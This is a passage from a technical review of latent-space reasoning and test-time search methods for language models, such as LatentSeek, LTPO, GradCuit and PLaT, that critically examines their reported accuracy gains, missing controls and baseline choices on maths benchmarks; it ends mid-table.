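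On SVAMP and MultiArith, the small model already has most of its lead after one round, before it has refitted its vectors to any solution. It beats the best of the others by 19 and 13 points, respectively. On GSM8K, it leads by only 1.8 points after one round and by 7.4 after 30. The vectors may explain the early lead, but so could other differences in architecture or training, because Kong and colleagues did not train a model of the same size without the vectors.

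The further rounds add 5.6 points on GSM8K, 4.1 on SVAMP and 5.0 on MultiArith, but they also give the model 30 attempts at each problem and a way to choose among them. A simple control would be to have the model write 30 solutions from the vectors fitted to the question, without refitting them, and keep the most likely one. Kong and colleagues don't report this control or a vote among 30 solutions. A vote could matter, since Chen and colleagues' energy-based refinement lost its advantage over ordinary written chains on GSM8K once the chains' answers were put to a vote.

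Refitting also takes a lot of computation. A gradient step takes about three times as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so 16 steps take about as much as writing 48 solutions. The model could write more than a thousand solutions with the arithmetic that 30 rounds require.

### Why refitting need not correct a mistake

The refit looks for vectors that would have made the written solution likely, and whether the solution is correct does not enter the calculation. Suppose the plan is a single number z, and the decoder writes the wrong solution with probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and the right one otherwise. At z = 0, the chances are equal. If the decoder happens to write the wrong solution, the refit maximises

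log(1/(1 + exp(−z))) − z²/2

where the second term is the price of leaving the prior, ignoring σ. The best value is z = 0.40, at which the wrong solution has a probability of 60 per cent. If the decoder had written the right solution, the refit would have moved z to −0.40 and made the right solution 60 per cent likely instead. In this example the refit reinforces whatever came out first.

A mistake can be corrected if the decoder gives it a low probability whatever the vectors are. In the pens example, a faulty solution might be "3 × 14 = 45. 45 − 9 = 36". A decoder trained on correct equations may give "45" such a low probability. The best-fitting vectors might then represent "multiply, then subtract", and the decoder could write 42 in the next round.

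A wrong plan can survive refitting if its arithmetic is correct. For example, the solution "14 − 9 = 5. 3 × 5 = 15" wrongly takes nine pens out of every box, but both equations are correct, so the refit can settle on it and the final selection can pick it. Refitting may therefore correct arithmetic slips while making a misreading of the question more likely to persist.

The vectors may preserve even slips, because the training solutions are so short that 64 vectors have ample room to store a wrong number along with everything else. The decoder also has a 64-token window, which can hold both the pens question and its solution, so on a problem that short it doesn't have to rely on the vectors for the plan.

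Refitting the vectors to a draft, even a poor one, could also help by bringing them closer to those the decoder learned to use, whether or not it corrects any mistakes. In training, the decoder always reads vectors fitted to a question and its solution together, but in the first round of a new problem it reads vectors fitted to the question alone. The missing control would help to test this explanation, because all 30 of its solutions would come from vectors fitted to the question alone.

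#### What the convergence proof covers

Kong and colleagues prove that alternating between writing and refitting never lowers a joint ELBO over solutions and vectors if neither step lowers it. This condition can fail in practice because the writing step draws one solution at random, which may be worse than the previous one.

A larger difficulty is that this ELBO measures agreement with the model's own probabilities. If both steps drew exact samples, the procedure would be Gibbs sampling, which resamples one unknown at a time while holding the other fixed. In the long run, it would produce each solution as often as the model would write it anyway, including the wrong ones. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from how the real procedure differs from Gibbs sampling, or from choosing the most likely solution at the end.

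That choice uses likelihood as a proxy for correctness. Kong and colleagues argue that this works because their training solutions are nearly all correct, and they acknowledge that with noisier data a likely solution may contain a common error. Likelihood also tends to favour short solutions, because each extra token multiplies the solution's probability by a number below one. They propose replacing likelihood with a verifier that reads the latent vectors, similar to the latent reward models described in the next sections.

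Ouali and colleagues tested the value of checking solutions, though during training, not at test time. In the last stage of training FLaRe, the model generates eight latent thoughts for each new question, and a decoder writes each one out as a solution. Solutions with the right answer go back through the encoder and become new training targets. The accuracy of the decoded solutions rose from 61.3 to 62.6 per cent with this check, and fell to 60.7 without it. The differences are small, but they suggest that fitting a model's vectors to its own unchecked solutions is not enough to improve accuracy.

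### Separating the planner from the writer

In Kong and colleagues' models, the plan exists before the text and the text then feeds back into it. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning*, keep the written text out of the planning altogether. Their system, PLaT, has a planner and a decoder with separate weights. The planner reads the question and produces a sequence of latent states,

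s_1 = φ(M(x)), s_(k+1) = φ(M(x, s_1, …, s_k))

where M is the planner's language model and φ is a small network that makes its output suitable as the next input. The decoder turns each state into up to eight tokens of text. It sees only that state and the tokens it has already written from it, not the question or any earlier text.

PLaT learns by reconstructing written solutions:

L = −Σ log p(y_k | s_k), summed over the pieces of text y_k

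This loss is almost the same as the one in *SIM-CoT*, but PLaT keeps its decoder after training because the decoder produces the answer. PLaT's pieces also have a fixed maximum length and may end in the middle of an equation. Planning continues until the decoder has written "The answer is:" and finished the answer, so the number of states varies with the problem.

Because the text never returns to the planner, a badly sampled token cannot cause an error in the next step. In the pens example, the decoder could write "3 × 14 = 45" from the first state and still write "42 − 9 = 33" from the second. But this means the written steps may disagree with one another, so a reader cannot assume that they explain the answer.

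Wang and colleagues measured how often a single attempt was correct and how often at least one of many attempts was. These are their results on GSM8K with a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, as percentages of problems:

| Method | 1 attempt | 32 attempts | 64 attempts | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 27.5 | 49.3 | 53.7 | 58.1 |
| CODI | 54.6 | 69.1 | 71.1 | 72.4 |
| PLaT | 36.2 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 80.6 |
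| Written chains | 50.0 | 86.6 | 90.5 | 93.2 |

PLaT is much less accurate than CODI with one attempt but overtakes it between 32 and 64 attempts. Written chains beat PLaT at every number of attempts. The same pattern appeared on MATH500 after training on longer solutions. PLaT solved 2.5 per cent of problems with one attempt and 44.8 per cent with 128, compared with 7.7 and 38.7 per cent for CODI and 16.2 and 77.7 per cent for written chains.

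PLaT's greater variety may come only from the decoder spreading probability over many answers, not from planning more ways to solve a problem. The planner is deterministic, so all 128 attempts use the same planned states and differ only in what the decoder draws from them. An answer that the decoder gives a probability of just 1 per cent has a 72 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 128 draws, so a wide spread of probability could be enough to produce high coverage.

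The researchers also drew ten pieces of text from each state. On average, 4.6 of the ten were different, and the researchers judged 4.3 of those compatible with the reference solution. They note that these are local alternatives in the text, not different complete solutions.

Giving PLaT's decoder more input did little to raise the model's low accuracy, though limited input is one possible cause. When the decoder also received the earlier states, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 36.2 to 38.5 per cent, and coverage fell from 80.6 to 78.9 per cent. When it received the question as well, single-attempt accuracy fell to 31.6 per cent.

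#### Putting the variety into the plan

MarCos also separates planning from writing, but its plan is partly random. At each step it draws a random vector R_k, which helps determine the next latent thought, and a separate layer can then write that thought out. In one artificial task, the model had to add a randomly chosen digit to a list of numbers at each step, and each digit activated its own dimension of R_k. When Liu and colleagues changed R_k by hand, the text and all later steps changed to match, without errors.

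On word problems, the random vector partly controlled wording. Raising four of its dimensions together made solutions up to 45 per cent longer but had little effect on accuracy. Removing the vector lowered accuracy on GSM8K only from 24.1 to 24.0 per cent when the training solutions were equations, and from 18.0 to 16.1 per cent when they were ordinary text. So sampling in a latent space, like sampling text, can produce rewordings of a single plan.

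FLaRe draws each plan from different noise, so its solutions vary. Ouali and colleagues tested it on GSM8K after the first stage of training. Decoding 16 solutions and counting a problem as solved if any of them was correct raised the score by 16.6 percentage points over a single solution, but voting among the 16 raised it by only 3.3 points. A system that generates varied candidates still needs a good way to choose among them, and Wang and colleagues leave this to future work for PLaT.

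### Planning edits to a written chain

A latent model can also help to revise text without writing any of it. Liu, Yu and Wu (2026), in *Thoughts-as-Planning*, start from a complete written chain and train a small model to predict what an edit would do to it. An encoder turns the problem and the current chain into a vector z of 512 numbers. For an edit a, a second network predicts the vector of the edited chain,

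z′ = z + f(z, a)

and a third predicts the reward that the chain would earn. The edits range from replacing a token to reordering steps or adding an example. At each round, the planner samples ten candidate edits, simulates three edits ahead for each and applies the one with the highest predicted reward. It then repeats the process on the new text.

The simulation takes a few milliseconds and avoids calling the large language model for every candidate, but it does not solve the problem of finding good candidates. Ten edits drawn at random from the millions of possible one-token replacements would almost never include the change from "45" to "42". The sampling would have to favour promising edits, and the description of the method does not explain how.

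The method's reported accuracy is 83.7 per cent on GSM8K and 73.2 on MATH, compared with 81.0 and 69.8 for the best alternative. It needed 47 edits on average, while the alternatives needed at least 150. There is good reason to distrust these figures, because the GSM8K score, the StrategyQA score of 33.9 and the average of 47 all reappear in a different table with identical margins of error. That table lists them as results for SuperNI, a set of instruction-following tasks, and XSum, a test of summarisation.

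Some of the scores are also implausible as measures of reasoning. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score about 50 per cent, and 33.9 would be worse than chance. LogiQA has four choices per question, so the reported 21.6 per cent is also below chance. The appendix calls the method "Prompt-as-Planning", which suggests that at least some of the results come from prompt-editing experiments.

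In tests of individual components on SuperNI and XSum, the latent model mainly saved computation. Replacing its predictions with actual runs of the language model raised accuracy on SuperNI slightly, from 83.6 to 84.0 per cent, but increased the number of calls from 48 to 120. Accuracy was highest when the planner simulated three edits and fell with four or five, which Liu and colleagues attribute to prediction errors that build up from one simulated edit to the next.

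## Optimising latent vectors inside an unchanged language model

Most of the latent searches described so far rely on a network trained for the purpose, such as an energy function or a learned prior. Three methods need no such network. They keep an ordinary language model's weights fixed and adjust some of its internal vectors while it works on a problem. LatentSeek adjusts the output of the last layer, LTPO adjusts the input to the first layer, and GradCuit adjusts a set of vectors halfway through the model.

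### Revising the states behind the first tokens

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seek in the Dark*, introduced LatentSeek. The model first writes a complete solution. The software then takes the last-layer hidden states behind the opening part, for instance the first 20 per cent of the tokens, and treats them as its variables z_1 to z_N. At each iteration, the matrix W turns every z_t into a token y_t, the model writes the rest of the solution from there, and the same model grades the result with a reward R between −1 and 0. The update is

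z_t ← z_t + η R ∇ log p(y_t | z_t)

This is the policy gradient from the discussion of written chains, applied to hidden states with step size η. The search stops when R passes a threshold or after a maximum number of iterations, typically ten.

Since R is never positive, an update can only push the states away from the tokens they just produced. As a simplified example, suppose the only possible tokens at one point in the pens solution are "45" and "42", and z_t consists of their logits, 3.2 and 3.0. The probabilities are then 55 and 45 per cent, and the draft contains "45". With a reward of −1 and a step size of 0.5, the logit for "45" falls to 2.975 and the logit for "42" rises to 3.225, so the next draft contains "42".

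However, as in GRPO, every position gets the same R, so if "×" had only a narrow lead over "+", the same update could replace it. Each edited token also depends only on its own state, not on the tokens before it, which can produce garbled text. Li and colleagues chose this independence deliberately, arguing that the search would otherwise concentrate on the first token, because all the others would depend on it.

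The gradient passes only through W, so computing it takes very little compute. Most of the compute in an iteration goes to writing a new solution and grading it. Most first drafts pass the grader, and the average number of iterations was 0.86 on GSM8K and 1.23 on MATH-500. Hard problems take much more time. When Ye and colleagues timed LatentSeek with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it took between 870 and 1,000 seconds for each AIME 2024 problem, compared with 63 seconds for a single written chain of thought.

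### Perturbing placeholder vectors

Ye and colleagues' own method, LTPO, is the placeholder search from the discussion of trajectory optimisers. It uses between two and ten placeholders and writes no text until the search is over. The reward for one placeholder is

C = −(1/k) Σ log p(v), summed over the k most probable next tokens v

and R is the average of C over all the placeholders. The formula gives a high score when one token dominates, because the runners-up then have very low probabilities. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give a reward of 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

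However, the formula could reward total uncertainty more than reasonable confidence if the search reached a region that produced it. If the model spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token would have a negative log-probability of 11.8, so the average of the top ten would also be 11.8. In an example from Ye and colleagues, two ordinary solutions earned rewards of only 4.8 and 6.4.

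With random noise ε of standard deviation σ, the update is

z ← z + η R(z + ε) ε/σ²

If z is a single number and the reward is 2.0 at a perturbation of +0.05 and 1.9 at −0.05, the true slope is 0.1/0.1 = 1. With σ = 0.1, the first perturbation gives an estimate of 2.0 × 0.05/0.01 = +10 and the second gives 1.9 × (−0.05)/0.01 = −9.5. The estimates average out to the true slope over many draws, but LTPO uses one draw per update, and a single estimate mostly reflects the direction of the noise. With rewards near 1.95, the standard deviation of a single estimate is about 20, so bringing the typical error down to the size of the slope would take almost 400 draws.

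Subtracting a baseline of 1.95 from both rewards would improve both estimates to +0.25, which is too small but in the right direction. The published update has no baseline. Log-probabilities have slopes with respect to the input vectors, except where the set of top tokens changes, and one backward pass could compute all of these slopes. Ye and colleagues use random perturbations instead because they regard the reward as non-differentiable.

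The experiments used much larger noise, with σ starting between 1 and 20. For Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, σ started at 10 and the learning rate was 0.01. If the reward is about 5, the first update changes each number by around 0.005, while the perturbation changes it by around 10. LTPO then answers from the vectors that achieved the highest reward during the search. Because LTPO computes rewards only for perturbed vectors, it may amount to drawing 20 random sets of vectors and keeping the one that makes the model most confident. Drawing all 20 sets around the starting point, without any updates, would test this, but Ye and colleagues do not report that control.

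An LTPO iteration is fast because it needs only one forward pass over the question and the placeholders. Twenty iterations took 1.86 seconds per AIME 2024 problem. The whole procedure took 32 seconds, about half the time for a written chain of thought, because the solutions that followed were half as long. Only the placeholder prompt includes an instruction to write concise solutions, so the wording may account for some of the time saved.

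### Inserting vectors at a middle layer

In LatentSeek, the gradient for a state comes only from the one token it produces. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, released in August 2026, place the vectors where the whole solution can send them a gradient. They add the sentence "Let's think about this problem and solve it step by step" after the question and run the text through the lower half of the layers. The hidden states of that sentence, about a dozen vectors, become the variables z. Every later token can attend to them in the upper layers, so the probability of every token depends on all of them. For a problem x and a solution y_1 to y_T, the update is

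z ← z + η R Σ ∇ log p(y_t | x, z, y_1, …, y_(t−1)), summed over all T tokens

The optimiser Adam sets the step sizes. In the pens example, the gradients from "45" and from the wrong final answer both reach the vectors, and updating them can change the model's approach from the first word onwards. The vectors never have to become tokens, so the text stays fluent.

The same model also provides the reward. It is given the question and the final answer, and judges the answer right (R = 0) or wrong (R = −1). The search ends when an answer is judged right, so every update follows an answer judged wrong and lowers the probability of the solution the model has just generated. The gradient contains no information about which alternative would be correct.

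Each GradCuit iteration takes more computation than an iteration of either of the other methods. GradCuit runs the finished solution forwards through the model, backpropagates to the middle layer, and then has the model write a complete new solution followed by a new verdict. It stops after at most ten updates.

### Accuracy against written chains and sampling

Li and colleagues tested LatentSeek on five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They used two answer formats, one with the answer in a LaTeX box and the other in JSON, a structured text format for programs. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five models.

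| Test | Format | Written chain | Voting | Best-of-N | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | boxed | 73.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | JSON | 61.6 | 61.8 | 62.0 | 77.2 |
| MATH-500 | boxed | 60.8 | 61.2 | 61.2 | 64.6 |
| MATH-500 | JSON | 45.8 | 45.7 | 47.1 | 51.0 |
| AIME 2024 | boxed | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| AIME 2024 | JSON | 0.7 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 7.3 |

The paper's headline gain of 15.2 points over Best-of-N on GSM8K comes from the JSON rows alone. With boxed answers, the gain is 2.8 points. Li and colleagues gave the sampling methods about as many samples as LatentSeek took iterations, but LatentSeek can stop immediately on an easy problem and use all ten iterations on a hard one.

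They also replaced the self-grading with a perfect verifier, which compares each answer with the correct one and returns 0 for a match and −1 for anything else. They report accuracy 19.1 points above written chains, though the averages in their tables give about 18.5. The search stops as soon as a correct answer appears, so the score measures whether the model produces one within the allowed number of attempts. A fair comparison would let the same verifier stop ordinary sampling at the first correct answer.

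Li and colleagues raised the limit to 256 iterations for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which then solved 7 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (23.3 per cent). They compare this favourably with GPT-4o's 9.3 per cent in one attempt. But every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing at random 256 times per problem, with a perfect verifier to check each guess, would solve about 22.6 per cent. The result on MATH-500, 82.8 per cent with an average of 62 iterations, is harder to explain by guessing because the answers are much more varied. But the closest competitor scored 81.8 per cent there with 256 samples and no access to the correct answers.

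Ye and colleagues compared LTPO with written chains and with the same placeholders left unoptimised, but not with voting or Best-of-N. The figures are average percentage accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Model | Written chain | Unoptimised placeholders | LTPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 41.5 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 42.4 | 45.9 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 54.5 | 54.4 | 56.8 |
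| Qwen3, 14 billion | 54.6 | 52.7 | 55.9 |

Two of the five tests are AIME exams, where each problem is worth 3.3 points. For Llama 3.1, three AIME problems account for about three-quarters of LTPO's advantage over unoptimised placeholders. Ye and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each test. With one fixed configuration, LTPO did worse than unoptimised placeholders on the three larger tests and beat them by one problem on each AIME exam.

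The limit on output length also affects the results, as it did for Kumar and colleagues' method. Qwen3 solved 10 per cent of AIME 2024 problems when limited to 4,096 tokens and 80 per cent when limited to 64,000. With the longer limit, it solved one more problem on AIME 2024 and two more on AIME 2025 using LTPO than using written chains of thought.

GradCuit has the broadest comparison, covering five models, both answer formats and three tests (GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions). Averaged over all 30 settings, GradCuit scored 64.5 per cent and written chains 57.9. Simple voting among five samples scored 62.1, ahead of LatentSeek at 60.8 and Best-of-5 at 60.1.

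GradCuit generated an average of 2.4 solutions per problem, compared with five for voting and Best-of-N, but this doesn't count the verdicts or backward passes. The baselines were also weaker than they could have been. Voting grouped answers only if they matched character for character, so "0.5" and "1/2" would have split the vote. When the model accepted several candidates, Best-of-N kept the last one. Both baselines sampled at a high temperature, which makes errors more likely, while GradCuit always used the most probable tokens. A stronger baseline would generate one solution with the most probable tokens and draw random samples only while the verifier rejects the answer.

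### Separating the gradient from the retries

Retrying with a moderately good grader can raise accuracy a great deal without any optimisation. Suppose a model answers correctly 60 per cent of the time, and its grader accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 chance of producing an accepted wrong one. If the model makes independent attempts until the grader accepts one, its final answer is right 0.48/0.56, or 86 per cent, of the time. The gain would be smaller in practice because real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a question is likely to misread it again.

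Li and colleagues ran two controls to show that LatentSeek's gradient matters, but neither separates the gradient's effect from the effect of retrying. In the first, they added random noise to the initial states once and had the model generate one new solution. Average accuracy on GSM8K with boxed answers was about 72 per cent, slightly below written chains of thought and 11 points below LatentSeek. This control had only one attempt and did not use a grader to decide whether to keep the result.

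In the second control, Li and colleagues replaced the self-grading with a constant reward of −1. Accuracy with JSON answers fell from 77.2 to 63.0 per cent, close to the 61.6 per cent for written chains of thought. They conclude that the reward's guidance is essential, but the control mainly removes the grader's ability to stop the search at a good answer. A constant −1 disables the stopping rule, so the search keeps moving away from right answers as well as wrong ones until its iterations run out. For any given draft, rewards of −0.3 and −1 give exactly the same direction and differ only in step length.

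Yu and colleagues provide a better test. They replaced GradCuit's gradient with a random direction at every step and kept the verifier as the stopping rule. They ran this version, and two simpler ones, with boxed answers on all five models and three tests, making 15 settings:

| Version | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Written chain | 60.5 |
| Extra sentence, vectors fixed | 62.0 |
| Extra sentence, random steps | 64.2 |
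| Extra sentence, gradient steps (full GradCuit) | 66.6 |

The extra sentence accounts for 1.5 points of the gain, random retries for another 2.2 and the gradient for the last 2.4. GradCuit beat random steps in 14 of the 15 settings and tied in the other. Each setting had only one run, but a result this consistent is unlikely to be luck.

Yu and colleagues also compare the random version with LatentSeek on three models. Random steps scored 60.6 per cent, and LatentSeek, which uses a reward and a gradient, scored 60.3. The random version benefited from the extra sentence, which added about 2 points on these models. Even so, the result gives little reason to think that LatentSeek's gradients find better solutions than random changes at a middle layer.

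GradCuit's gradient may contribute less than the last row suggests, because the random steps were far shorter. Each random step had a total length equal to the learning rate, 0.001. Adam's first step changes every number by about 0.001, so with a dozen vectors of 3,072 numbers each, as in the smallest Llama model, its total length is about 0.19. The gradient version therefore moved nearly 200 times as far, and some of its 2.4 points could come from the distance moved rather than the direction. Testing random steps of the same length would show how much the direction matters. Even such tiny random steps helped, presumably because a slight disturbance is enough to tip a close choice between two tokens, after which the model writes a different solution.

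### Results that depend on the prompt

The gains also depend heavily on how well the model does before any search. The scores below are from three papers, all for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the GSM8K test.

| Source | Format for LatentSeek | Written chain | LatentSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | boxed | 50.2 | 78.5 |
| Li and colleagues | JSON | 69.1 | 83.7 |
| Ye and colleagues | boxed | 76.9 | 53.2 |
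| Ye and colleagues | JSON | 76.9 | 83.7 |
| Yu and colleagues | boxed | 81.7 | 82.6 |
| Yu and colleagues | JSON | 76.6 | 78.2 |

With boxed answers, LatentSeek's measured effect is a 28-point gain, a 1-point gain or a 24-point loss, depending on the comparison. Ye and colleagues used the official LatentSeek code but got 53.2 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for Li and colleagues. Another table in Ye and colleagues' paper gives 49.9 per cent for what appears to be the same run. Their single written-chain baseline used its own prompt with a boxed answer, so the comparison in the fourth row mixes formats. The largest gain in the table is measured against a written-chain score of 50.2 per cent, which is 31 points below what Yu and colleagues obtained from the same model. Most of that gain may come from recovering answers that the prompt or the answer-extraction software had lost.

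Other figures from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 68.1 per cent on GSM8K with boxed answers and 15.3 per cent on the same problems with JSON answers. LatentSeek raised the JSON score to 44.2 per cent, still far below the score for an ordinary written chain with boxed answers. For some models and tests, the reward also included a term for following the format.

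The choice of learning rate can change the ranking as well. Yu and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each method on MATH-500 with the 3-billion-parameter Llama. LatentSeek scored between 47.6 and 51.8 per cent, and GradCuit between 51.4 and 53.8. The main comparison lists LatentSeek at 47.6, the bottom of its range, and GradCuit at 53.6, near the top of its own. With each method at its best learning rate, GradCuit's lead shrinks from 6 percentage points to 2.

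### Confidence and self-grading as stand-ins for correctness

All these searches depend on a score that the model itself supplies. Li and colleagues checked the self-grading against the true answers for every solution LatentSeek explored on GSM8K, and it was right 82.7 per cent of the time. When most solutions are correct, even a grader that accepts everything will usually be right. The 14-billion-parameter model graded correctly 89.8 per cent of the time, but accepting every first draft would have been right 91.8 per cent of the time. The two figures cover different sets of solutions, because the first also includes the attempts that follow rejected drafts, many of which are wrong.

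A grader is most useful when it can detect the errors the model tends to make. If the same network writes and grades a solution, a misunderstanding can affect both steps. In Li and colleagues' experiments, replacing self-grading with a perfect verifier raised accuracy by 10 points on GSM8K and 18 points on MATH-500, so the grader's mistakes lower accuracy more on harder problems.

LTPO's confidence reward is a more indirect measure, because it is calculated only from the token the model would write after each placeholder, before any of the solution exists. Ye and colleagues describe a failure on a problem whose goal is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 with only 0s and 2s as digits. The correct answer, 2220, received a reward of 4.8, while a fluent but muddled solution that gave the answer 120 received 6.4. They also prove that a small step towards higher confidence makes a correct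 answer more likely only if the slopes of confidence and correctness point in broadly the same direction (a positive dot product). This condition fails near a wrong answer in which the model is very confident, and the search gets stuck.

In *Beyond Confidence* (September 2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues looked for a signal that distinguishes justified from unjustified confidence. They prepended optimised vectors to each question, added a little noise to the vectors eight times, and measured how much the model's confidence in its solution varied. Across five models, accuracy on MATH-500 was 17 to 29 percentage points higher for the half of the questions with the steadiest confidence than for the other half. Among questions with similar average confidence, steadiness still predicted accuracy for four of the models, but for the smallest Qwen model the remaining difference was too small to be reliable.

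Steady confidence suggests that an answer is correct but does not prove it. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one has the steadier confidence 67 to 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Their method, TASCO, searches for vectors that make the model's confidence both high and steady. In one version, the loss is

L(v) = H(v) + λ Var[c(v + ε)]

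where v is the set of prefix vectors, H is the average entropy of the next-token distributions, and the second term is the variance of the confidence c over eight noisy copies of v. The other version is cheaper. It takes the gradient g of the entropy, moves v a fixed distance ρ in the direction that makes the entropy worse, and then reduces the entropy at that point:

L(v) = H(v + ρ g/‖g‖)

TASCO assigns a high loss to a prefix whose entropy is low but rises sharply after a small move. Suppose one prefix has an entropy of 0.2 that rises to 0.9 at distance ρ, and another has an entropy of 0.3 that rises to 0.4 at the same distance. TASCO would choose the second, although minimising entropy alone would favour the first.

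TASCO fits one prefix to all the questions in a test, without their answers, and uses it for every question. It therefore uses more information than LatentSeek or LTPO, which work on one question at a time. Its evaluation is still useful here because Gu and colleagues repeated the comparison with LTPO using three random seeds. The table shows average accuracy on five tests, with standard deviations. TTSV is an earlier method that optimises a shared prefix for confidence alone, and the TASCO column is for the version that needs less computation.

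| Model | Written chain | LTPO | TTSV | TASCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 21.9 ± 0.5 | 28.6 ± 2.2 | 32.9 ± 1.4 | 36.4 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 30.8 ± 1.8 | 35.7 ± 2.8 | 42.7 ± 3.2 | 47.8 ± 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.1 ± 0.8 | 27.5 ± 0.9 | 25.0 ± 1.6 | 29.2 ± 0.8 |

LTPO's gain of 6.7 points on the smallest model is well above the variation between runs. Its gain of 1.4 points on Llama is not much larger than that variation and far smaller than the 6.3 points Ye and colleagues reported for the same model on a different set of tests. Optimising for confidence alone lowered Llama's average slightly, while also requiring steadiness raised it by 3 points.

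The Qwen models started from low scores, so part of the large gains could have come from the prefix merely getting them to lay out solutions properly. One example, however, shows a difference in reasoning. When asked to solve (x − 3)³ + (x − 7)³ = (2x − 10)³, the model with the confidence-only prefix divided both sides by 2x − 10, which is zero at x = 5, and so lost that solution. With TASCO's prefix, it found all three solutions. More generally, the confidence-only prefix made the model's predictions very certain within the first 5 per cent of the text, while TASCO's prefix kept more alternatives open at that stage.

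### Latent search over images and text

Models that read images can fail by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly about what it shows. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Token-Disentangled Latent Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Reasoning* that a single reward for every position cannot correct both kinds of error. They tested LatentSeek on two such models, using either a reward for reasoning or one for perception. With either reward, it scored between 0.6 and 1.9 points below written chains of thought on three perception tests. On three reasoning tests, it scored between 1.1 points below written chains and 1.0 point above them. DMLR, which optimises latent vectors for confidence and feeds image information into them, scored slightly below written chains in three of the four averages and about a point above in the fourth.

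Ma and colleagues' method edits the last-layer states behind the first half of a solution, much like LatentSeek, but sends different rewards to different positions. To find the visual tokens, it blacks out patches of the image and selects the tokens whose probabilities change most. Of the others, it selects those where the model is least certain and treats them as reasoning tokens. The main part of the loss is

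L = −R_vis Σ log p(y_i | z_i) − R_rea Σ log p(y_i | z_i) + μ ‖z − z^(0)‖²

with the first sum over visual tokens and the second over reasoning tokens. R_vis rises when the solution pays more attention to the image than the first draft did, and R_rea rises when the image makes the answer more likely than the question alone would. The last term limits drift in the same way as latent anchoring. In one example, the first draft counts one dog in a photograph. After the update, the model mentions a second dog, partly hidden behind a couch, and gets the count right.

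This is also one of the few comparisons in which the sampling methods used about as much compute as the new method. All three methods generated 17 solutions per problem, and the estimated GPU time was 44 seconds for the new method, 39 for voting and 43 for Best-of-N. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model and tests | Written chain | Voting | Best-of-N | Separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
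| Qwen2.5-VL, perception | 65.4 | 65.9 | 67.0 | 68.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reasoning | 67.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 69.9 |
| InternVL3.5, perception | 65.8 | 66.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| InternVL3.5, reasoning | 70.0 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 72.1 |

The method beats Best-of-N by 0.5 to 1.6 points. After searching, it chooses its final answer by a vote among all its solutions, with the reward as a tie-breaker. Matching each reward to the right tokens contributes less than the method's name suggests. When Ma and colleagues assigned the rewards to tokens at random on four of the tests with the Qwen model, the method kept almost 60 per cent of its gain over written chains in perception and 80 per cent in reasoning.

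## Sampling latent trajectories, scoring them and deciding when to stop

In GradCuit's tests, random changes followed by a check on the answer raised accuracy almost as much as the gradient did. A simpler kind of search, which uses no gradient, produces several latent trajectories for one problem, scores them and answers from the best one. This is easy with written chains because the next-token probabilities can be used both to sample different chains and to rank them. Coconut and CODI are deterministic and give their latent thoughts no probabilities, so researchers have to add a source of variation and a way to rank the results.

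### Adding noise to a deterministic model

You, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models*, tried two sources of variation. One is dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction p of a network's units. Software normally disables it after training, but leaving it on makes every run slightly different. The other adds a random vector to each latent thought before the model reads it:

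z_t* = z_t + ε_t

where each number in ε_t comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

Coverage, the share of problems for which at least one trajectory leads to the right answer, rose with the number of samples for both added noise and dropout, and dropout's was almost always higher. Plots of one easy and one hard question suggest a reason. Added noise scattered the thoughts evenly around the original, while dropout pushed them further away in particular directions, which helps when the original is far from a correct trajectory.

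The right amount of noise depends on the model. GPT-2 models worked best with p between 0.1 and 0.3 and σ between 0.5 and 0.7, while 1-billion-parameter models based on Llama worked best with both between 0.01 and 0.03. The benefit of drawing more samples also varied. On GSM8K, one Llama-based model rose from 44.5 per cent with a single run to 64.9 per cent coverage with 16 samples, while a 4-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3 rose only from 37.5 to 39.7 per cent.

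### Learning to choose a trajectory

Coverage counts a problem as solved even if there is no way to tell which trajectory was right. You et al. trained LatentRM to choose one. It is a copy of Coconut with an extra output that gives each latent thought a score r. They drew eight trajectories for each training problem and had the model finish the problem 128 times from every thought. The share of correct endings became that thought's label y. With six thoughts in a trajectory, this takes 8 × 6 × 128 = 6,144 endings per problem.

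Training compares the eight candidates at the same position t:

p_(t,n) = exp(r_(t,n)) / Σ exp(r_(t,m)), summed over the eight candidates m

L = −Σ y_(t,n) log p_(t,n), summed over positions t and candidates n

With just two candidates scoring 2 and 1, the values of p are 0.73 and 0.27. Adding 5 to both scores leaves these values unchanged, so LatentRM can't reduce its loss by scoring every attempt at an easy problem highly. It has to learn how good and bad attempts at the same problem differ.

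The table shows the accuracy, in per cent, of different ways of choosing among Coconut's trajectories. GSM-Hard is the version of GSM8K with larger numbers. The paper describes this test as using eight samples, although one caption gives 32.

| Method of choosing | GSM8K | GSM-Hard |
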